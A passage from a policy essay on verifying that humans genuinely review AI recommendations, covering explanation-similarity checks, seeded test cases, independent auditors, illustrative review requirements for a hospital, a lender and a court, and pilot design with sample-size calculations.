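If two explanations each contain 40 different runs of text and share 30 of them, they contain 50 different runs between them, so their similarity is 30 ÷ 50, or 0.6. The software should first exclude standard legal wording, which explanations in similar cases legitimately share. This check is less useful now that chatbots can word the same empty explanation in 300 ways. A tougher test is to give a colleague one explanation and three similar files and ask which file it belongs to. If colleagues choose correctly no more than one time in three, the explanations are not about the cases. A chatbot that has read the file can still write an explanation that passes, so this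 tests the explanation more than whether the person deliberated.

**Comparing first and final judgments** works only where people judge before they see the AI's answer. An auditor can look for first entries that are always the same, that people make within seconds, or that match the AI suspiciously often. If a doctor working without help is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question and the AI is right 90% of the time, they must disagree in at least 10% of cases. If the doctor's first entries match the AI's answers 97% of the time, the doctor has either improved a great deal or seen the answers first. Frequent changes of mind are not a bad sign in themselves.

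### Watching people and repeating their work

Direct observation suits steps that people carry out aloud. *A quality improvement initiative using peer audit and feedback to improve compliance* describes a form that Swiss operating theatre staff used to observe their colleagues. The observer noted whether everyone stopped work and whether someone read the items from the list or recited them from memory. For each item, the observer also noted whether it was read out, checked against another source, such as the patient's wristband, and confirmed by a second person. These details distinguish a real check from a recital better than a tick on the list does.

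People can behave better while an observer is present, then stop when the observer leaves. Hospitals in Colorado reduced this problem by using familiar staff as observers, and hospitals in Copenhagen did so by leaving cameras running. Turley and Brindle (2026), in *Mining the Gap*, favour continuous video because people gradually forget about it. They discuss a Belgian study that used video to rate teams' communication, attitude and engagement as well as the items they completed. Filming requires consent from staff and patients, which an employer will probably lose by using the recordings to punish people.

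Observation is much less useful for checking a loan officer who reads silently at a desk. In that case, an organisation can have a second person decide a random sample of cases again, without seeing the AI's output or the first decision. Reviewing 500 of 10,000 cases at 20 minutes each takes 167 hours. If five of the 500 decisions were wrong, the best estimate of the error rate is 1%, but the true rate could easily be between 0.3% and 2.3%. Two careful people will also disagree about some cases, so the organisation needs to know how often its best reviewers disagree with each other before it blames anyone.

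The sample has to be random, and appealed cases can't replace it. In September 2026, social media posts claimed that UnitedHealth's tool had a 90% error rate. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*, traces the story to 2023. The lawsuit's figure is the share of appealed denials that were later reversed, and according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appeal. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the figure is weak evidence of whether the other 99.8% were wrongly denied.

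### Seeded cases

Airports test screeners' attention during ordinary work with threat image projection, in which software occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners get immediate feedback: if they spot the threat and press a button, they learn that it was a test, and if they clear the bag, they get a message about the missed threat. The airport knows the right answer in advance, and no passenger loses a bag because of a test image.

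Seeding errors also addresses people's tendency to miss things that rarely appear. In a laboratory experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, published in *Nature* in 2005, volunteers searched cluttered images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Errors by a good AI system are also rare. Seeding makes errors more common, which may keep reviewers alert, but they might do worse if the seeding stopped.

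A lender could take an old application, change the name and dates, and show the officer an AI recommendation that the file contradicts, such as one that counts a repaid loan as still outstanding. Once the officer decides, the software reveals the test and withdraws the file before any letter goes out. A hospital should use archived scans under a fictitious name and never put a false finding into a real patient's record, where another doctor could act on it.

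Suppose each reviewer gets 10 seeded errors and has to catch at least five. If the reviewer catches each one with probability p, independently of the others, then:

chance of passing = sum, for k from 5 to 10, of C(10, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(10 − k)

Here C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k errors from 10.

| Reviewer's true catch rate | Passes with 5 of 10 | Passes with 10 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
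| 20% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 40% | 37% | 24% |
| 50% | 62% | 59% |
| 70% | 95% | 98% |

Ten seeded errors are enough to distinguish a reviewer who catches 20% from one who catches 70%, but too few to judge reviewers in between. Doubling the number barely helps with someone who catches half. Among 100 reviewers who all catch 70%, about five will fail by chance, so a first failure is a reason to send that person more seeded files rather than to discipline them.

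Some planted files should contain correct recommendations, because a reviewer who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

Seeding 10 files in every 1,000 adds only about 1% to reviewers' work. The main effort is in writing files that look real and replacing them regularly, because staff soon learn to spot an applicant with no earlier correspondence, and they tell each other. Managers should announce that seeding takes place without revealing which files are planted. The best source of material is the AI's past mistakes, found by reviewing random samples, because reviewers who practise only on obvious mistakes may learn to catch only those.

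Seeded cases can also help to distinguish a deliberation step that was only recorded from one that was done but didn't work. If an officer missed the repaid loan and never opened the bank statement that proves the repayment, the officer probably recorded the step without doing it. If the officer read the statement and still accepted the AI's answer, more enforcement won't help, and the officer may need training or a better question.

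### Who should audit

Turley and Brindle point out that in an ordinary hospital audit, a member of the team reports whether it did the checklist, and that person may be under pressure to report good results. The nurse in Copenhagen who ticked the boxes was in the same position. The Swiss hospitals also collected their own figures, and nobody outside checked them.

An auditor needs to know the work well enough to recognise a bad review and have nothing to gain from a good score. A loan officer from another branch or a doctor from another hospital could do it, as long as they do not report to the manager whose productivity targets are at stake. Someone outside the department should choose the sample and keep the list of seeded files. The company that sells the AI would be a poor auditor, because each error that reviewers catch is also evidence against its product.

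Organisations should also expect an occasional test from outside. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover US government investigators had carried mock weapons and explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Those airports had used projected threat images for years. The two tests are not directly comparable, because the investigators tested the whole checkpoint and could hide items on their bodies. That difference is a good reason to run both. A regulator could similarly send an insurer test claims that only someone who had read the medical notes would approve.

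The auditor also needs records to examine. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Kerry Thornhill asks Colorado to require records, made at the time of the decision, of what human decision-makers considered. An organisation should keep these records where the people being audited cannot edit them.

### Why people tick boxes

Much box-ticking is a matter of arithmetic. An official who must close 60 cases in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each. If an honest review takes 12, the official can finish only 40, and the other 20 will get a signature at best. A manager can do this sum before auditing a single file:

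hours needed = number of cases × minutes per honest review ÷ 60

If the required reviews take more hours than staff have, some of the forms will be false however the manager words them. The organisation then has to hire more people, require the step in fewer cases, or admit that nobody reviews some cases.

Other targets reward agreement with the algorithm directly. The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers told naviHealth staff to keep patients' nursing home stays within 1% of the length the algorithm predicted. A coordinator who thinks carefully and disagrees then gets a worse evaluation than one who accepts the prediction without thinking. Agreement is also useless as evidence that the algorithm is right, because the target rewards staff for agreeing.

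Staff often know a procedure but don't carry it out. *Awareness and implementation of the time-out procedure among surgical teams*, a survey of hospitals in Zhongshan, China, found that staff scored 76% on a test of their knowledge of the time-out but carried it out only 45% of the time. The study suggests that workflow and hierarchy explain the gap, and describes surgeons hurrying between wards, outpatients and the operating theatre. More training would do little about that. The Belgian study also found that surgeons with more experience were less likely to complete the checklist. If the surgeon has always left by the time of the sign-out, the hospital should move the sign-out earlier.

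Liability pushes people in the same direction, because a doctor, like a Kentucky judge, may expect less blame for a mistake after following the software's recommendation. In September 2026 California's governor vetoed AB 2575, which covered protection for clinicians who override such software and responsibility when they do not. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) notes that the state left professional judgment with clinicians but did not enact the protections for disagreeing with an algorithm. The state passed more than 20 other AI-related laws that season, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*.

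Institutions have their own reason to want complete forms. An opposing lawyer can easily find a blank box in a patient's file, but a false tick is usually discovered only if someone was watching. Having to publish completion figures, as Ontario's hospitals did, adds to the pressure. An employer who wants honest records has to make it safer for staff to report a skipped step than to tick the box falsely. The form can include a "not done" option with a line for the reason, and managers can use those entries to see where the process fails. They should worry more about a department that never uses the option than about one that does.

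## Writing the rule: model requirements for a hospital, a lender and a court

Staff can report a skipped step honestly only if the rule specifies what the step was. Many policies ask for no more than "appropriate human review". A hospital might choose between these two clauses:

- Vague: "The hospital shall ensure appropriate human review of diagnoses suggested by AI."
- Precise: "Before telling a patient that they can go home, the discharging doctor must record one dangerous alternative to the diagnosis, with a finding for it and a finding against it."

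| What an inspector wants to know | Under the vague clause | Under the precise clause |
|---|---|---|
| Which cases needed a review? | The hospital can decide afterwards | Every discharge after an AI suggestion |
| Who had to do it? | Anyone who opened the file | The discharging doctor |
| Was it in time? | No deadline to compare with | The entry should be earlier than the discharge |
| What did the reviewer do? | A signature may be the only evidence | The inspector can look for both findings in the patient's notes |

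Australia's *Accountability* guidance resembles the vague clause. It asks agencies what processes ensure that final judgment lies with the decision-maker "where appropriate", leaving them to decide when that is. This is tolerable as advice to agencies that will write their own procedures, but an inspector could not enforce it. Colorado's adopted rules are much stricter about evidence. Under them, according to a law firm quoted by Staney, "saying 'a human made the final call' is not, by itself, a rebuttal."

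The three requirements below are illustrations. Nobody has tested them as a whole, and their numbers are guesses that a pilot should replace.

### A hospital: AI-assisted diagnosis before discharge

| Part | Illustrative requirement |
|---|---|
| Trigger | AI software has suggested a diagnosis, and the doctor plans to send home an emergency patient who has chest pain, breathlessness or a sudden severe headache, or who has come back within 72 hours |
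| Person | The discharging doctor, who may reject the AI's diagnosis, order tests and delay the discharge without anyone's approval. Trainees do the step with a senior doctor |
| Step | Before telling the patient that they can go home, the doctor enters the likeliest diagnosis, one dangerous alternative, a finding for and against each, and the test or follow-up that would settle the matter |
| Record | The software saves the entries, the time, the AI's suggestion and the software version. The doctor can add to the entries later but not change them |
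| Check | Each month a senior doctor from another hospital compares 40 random entries with the patients' notes, and reviews 20 discharges outside the trigger. Every doctor also diagnoses 20 archived cases a year, some with a wrong AI suggestion |
| Exceptions | The patient leaves against advice, or the hospital has declared a major incident. The doctor selects "not done" and gives the reason |
| Consequence | The software holds the discharge letter until the doctor completes the entries or selects "not done". If more than 10% of the sampled entries do not match the notes, the hospital has 60 days to make time for the step, or must switch off the AI's suggestions |

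The form's timing matters most. Showing it when the doctor signs the discharge letter is too late, because the patient may already have arranged a lift home. Penda's clinicians found it uncomfortable to take back advice at that stage.

The list of symptoms keeps the workload bearable. If a department sends home 200 patients a day and 50 of them meet the trigger, spending three minutes on each takes two and a half hours of doctors' time, compared with ten hours for all 200. The list also covers some cases where the AI is confident but wrong, because it does not depend on the AI's confidence. It will miss dangerous illnesses with unusual symptoms, so the outside doctor also reviews discharges that did not meet the trigger.

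The main penalty falls on the hospital, because it controls whether doctors have time for the step.

An emergency doctor could fairly object that two and a half hours a day is a lot to take from a crowded waiting room, where a delay might harm someone nobody has examined yet. That doctor might limit the step to patients who return within 72 hours, because their first diagnosis is already in doubt. A short-staffed department should probably start with those patients. Naming a dangerous alternative may also lead doctors to order unnecessary scans, so the hospital should count scans as well as missed diagnoses.

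### A lender: refusal recommended by a model

| Part | Illustrative requirement |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A model recommends refusing a loan of $5,000 or more. For every two such files, the software adds one that the model would approve |
| Person | A loan officer with authority to approve the loan, whose pay and targets do not depend on agreeing with the model |
| Step | The officer reads the file and enters a provisional decision and the fact that decides it. The software then shows the model's recommendation and main factors. The officer marks whether each factor is true of this applicant, then makes the final decision |
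| Record | Both entries and their times, the documents opened, the model version and every change to the applicant's data |
| Check | The lender seeds ten files in every 1,000, half of them with correct recommendations. An officer from another branch decides 50 random cases a month again without seeing the score |
| Exceptions | The law forbids the loan, for example because the applicant is too young. Suspected fraud goes to a specialist team |
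| Consequence | The lender may not send a refusal without both entries. If it does, a different officer decides the application again within ten days. If officers catch fewer than half of 40 seeded errors, the lender stops using the model for refusals until they pass a new test |

Without the added files, hiding the recommendation would be pointless, because officers would know that the model had recommended refusing every application they received. Mixing in approvals makes officers less certain of the recommendation but adds work. A lender with 600 recommended refusals a month would review 900 files, which takes 150 hours at ten minutes each. The added files also let officers catch some loans that the model should not have approved.

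Officers have to check the model's factors one at a time because a factor such as "two loans outstanding" is easier to test than a score. The provisional decision serves mainly as a record for auditors, because the evidence on judging first is mixed.

The exception for fixed legal rules is deliberately narrow. Crenshaw asked Colorado to exempt tools that apply cut-offs people have set in advance, arguing that they involve no discretion. That argument is convincing for a minimum age. A credit-score cut-off of 620 is also a fixed rule, but the score is a model's estimate and may be wrong about the applicant. The requirement therefore still covers refusals based on a score.

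Lenders will object to the cost. Crenshaw complained that Colorado had published no figures for what its rules would cost businesses. It asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties, a grace period, or staged dates that put the duties with the greatest impact, such as human review, first. A lender could stage its reviews the same way, starting with loans above $20,000 and lowering the threshold once it knows how long a review takes.

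A consumer advocate might want applicants to take part earlier. Under the Colorado Department of Law's August draft, people who asked for a review after a refusal could explain what they disputed and send evidence. If they corrected their data, the organisation had to decide again using the corrected data. A lender could instead tell applicants the main factor against them and give them five days to reply before it decides. This would reveal errors that no officer could find in the file, but some applicants need an answer sooner.

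### A court: pretrial detention with a risk score

| Part | Illustrative requirement |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The prosecutor asks for detention or money bail, and the court has a risk score for the defendant |
| Person | The judge, who may depart from the score in either direction. No clerk or AI may draft the entries |
| Step | Before opening the score, the judge enters a provisional decision and the main reason. After reading it, the judge names a fact that supports the final decision and is not in the score, or enters "None", and explains why detention, bail or release suits the risk in this case |
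| Record | The entries, the score and the data behind it go into the case file. Both sides receive them the same day |
| Check | Retired judges from other counties read a random 5% of the entries and compare the stated facts with the file. The court publishes detention rates by race and county for defendants with similar scores |
| Exceptions | The law leaves the judge no choice. If a legal deadline is about to pass, the judge gives oral reasons and completes the entries within 24 hours |
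| Consequence | A defendant detained without complete entries gets a new hearing before a different judge within 48 hours |

The judge must complete the step whenever the prosecutor makes the request, so releasing the defendant or agreeing with the score does not reduce the writing required. Courts where prosecutors make no such request could instead require the step for a list of charges.

Giving both sides the data behind the score lets them check it for errors and takes the court very little work. The defendant is the person most likely to notice that a missed court date in the data belongs to someone else with the same name.

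The court's check is weaker than a lender's because judges have to be independent. A court manager who graded judges on their decisions could influence those decisions, so the retired judges check only whether the stated facts are in the file. No one may plant a false score in a real defendant's case, either.

Lawyers on each side would want to change the penalty. A defence lawyer could argue that the order should lapse at once, because nobody should spend two days in jail over a field the judge left blank. A prosecutor would reply that a blank field shouldn't free a dangerous person. The new hearing is a compromise, and a state with a strong presumption of release might reasonably prefer that the order lapse immediately. Judges may also dislike showing the parties a provisional decision, since a party would be tempted to appeal if the judge later changed it. The court could show the provisional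 decision only to the auditors, but the defendant would then lose some useful evidence.

### Prescribing a step or a result

These three requirements prescribe what people must do. A regulator could instead set a result, such as catching 60% of seeded errors, and let each organisation decide how to achieve it. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, describe a third option, requiring firms to study their own risks and write a plan for controlling them.

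In their analysis, prescriptive rules are workable when the regulated organisations do similar things and use stable technology, because one method then suits most of them. Rules about results are workable when the regulator can measure those results cheaply. Required planning makes most sense when neither condition holds.

A state's criminal courts apply the same law and often use the same score, and the results of detaining someone are hard to measure, which favours a prescribed step. Lenders differ more from each other, but seeded files make their catch rate fairly easy to measure, so a financial regulator could set a target and treat the illustrative step as one way of meeting it. Planning suits emergency departments best, perhaps with a short compulsory minimum, because they vary in staffing, patients and software, and some missed diagnoses come to light only at another hospital.

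A hospital could map its decision points the way food safety rules require American meat and poultry plants to map production. The plants must identify every point where they can control a hazard, set a limit for each, monitor it and correct any breach. Inspectors can read the plan and the records, and take their own samples. A rule should avoid the flaw in a Massachusetts law that required firms to write plans for reducing their use of toxic chemicals but did not require them to follow the plans.

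Rules that require a result can also fail. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017) describes how Volkswagen evaded American emissions limits for seven years, and how medicine bottles passed a child-resistance test but were so hard to open that frustrated adults left them open. A lender with a target for catching seeded errors could likewise teach staff to recognise the planted files, or meet the target by overriding the model constantly. The regulator would also need to limit how many correct recommendations officers overturn. Early American air bags passed tests with dummies the size of an average man but endangered children and smaller adults, so the regulator should include unusual applicants among the seeded files.

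*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) objects more broadly to prescriptive rules, arguing that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for them. It favors flexible management duties backed by vigilant human oversight, though it accepts performance tests for narrow, well-defined tools. The objection is weaker against a deliberation requirement, which regulates the person using the AI. A doctor can name a dangerous alternative to a diagnosis whichever model suggested it. The paper's own examples also show how easily vigilance can fail. In 2018 a self-driving car in Arizona detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before killing her, while the person supervising the car was allegedly watching television on a phone.

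None of this research settles the choice by experiment. *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) found little empirical work on how well rules about results perform. The UK government's *Goals-based and rules-based approaches to regulation* also found few systematic studies, and noted that most real schemes are hybrids. One kind sets a general goal and offers a safe harbour, a specified method that counts as compliance. A health regulator could require hospitals to keep overreliance on AI low, accept the illustrative step as a safe harbour, and let a hospital use another method if test results support it.

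### Designing the pilot

Each organisation should pilot its requirement before making it permanent. The pilot should randomly assign reviewers, rather than cases, so that some use the new step while the others work as before.

Suppose reviewers now accept 60% of wrong outputs, and the organisation wants to know whether the step reduces this to 50%. The number of wrong outputs needed in each group is:

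n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.6 and p₂ is 0.5. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a difference where there is none, and the 0.84 gives the pilot an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size (its power). Each group needs about 385 wrong outputs. If the AI errs in 5% of cases, each group has to make about 7,700 decisions to encounter that many.

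The true number is higher because one reviewer's decisions resemble each other. Twenty answers from one careless officer contain less information than one answer each from 20 officers. To allow for this clustering, the organisation multiplies n by:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of wrong outputs each reviewer sees, and ρ measures how alike one reviewer's responses are, from 0 (no more than anyone else's) to 1 (identical). With 20 wrong outputs per reviewer, each group needs:

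| ρ | Wrong outputs | Decisions if the AI errs in 5% | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 385 | 7,700 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 751 | About 15,000 | 38 |
| 0.10 | 1,117 | About 22,300 | 56 |

Few emergency departments have 76 doctors to divide into two groups, so several hospitals would have to run the pilot together.

Someone also has to determine which outputs were wrong. Having experts recheck 15,000 decisions at 20 minutes each would take 5,000 hours per group. A lender can avoid most of this work by giving each officer 20 deliberately wrong recommendations, drawn from a large pool so that the result does not depend on a few unusual files. Hospitals can use archived cases, though doctors may take more care over these than they would on a busy night. Courts can randomise by case number, as Dane County did, and look for real scores that staff calculated from faulty records, though finding enough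 of them may take years.

The pilot must also count new mistakes. If the AI errs in 5% of cases, overturning just one more in every 190 correct outputs would cancel the gain. To detect this, experts should check every override in both groups without knowing which group the reviewer was in. Such a small rise is hard to measure even in a large pilot, so the organisation should record each reviewer's overrides for a few months before the pilot and publish the range of uncertainty with the result.

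If enough staff are available, a third group could see the AI's recent error rate on the screen instead of filling in the form. If that works as well as the form, the organisation can drop the form and save staff the typing.

### A date on which the rule lapses

A compulsory form tends to survive because no manager wants to be the person who removed a safeguard. The rule should therefore end automatically unless someone shows that it works. An illustrative clause might read:

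> This requirement takes effect on 1 July 2027. It lapses on 30 June 2029 unless an independent evaluator has published pilot results showing that reviewers who used the step accepted fewer wrong outputs, and that the errors it prevented outweighed those it created. If the results are inconclusive, the regulator may extend the requirement once, for twelve months.

Both groups' results should be ready several months before the deadline, so staff have time to prepare for either outcome. The evaluator should fix the sample size and the relative weight of each kind of error before the pilot starts. Otherwise a hospital that likes its form could choose weights afterwards that favor it, for example by counting one missed clot as equal to 50 unnecessary scans.

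An organisation that dislikes the rule may instead be tempted to run a pilot too small to detect any effect and wait for the requirement to lapse at the deadline. The clause could prevent this by keeping the requirement in force, at the organisation's expense, until the organisation has tested the planned number of cases.

Only the added step should lapse. Any legal duty to give applicants or defendants reasons would remain.
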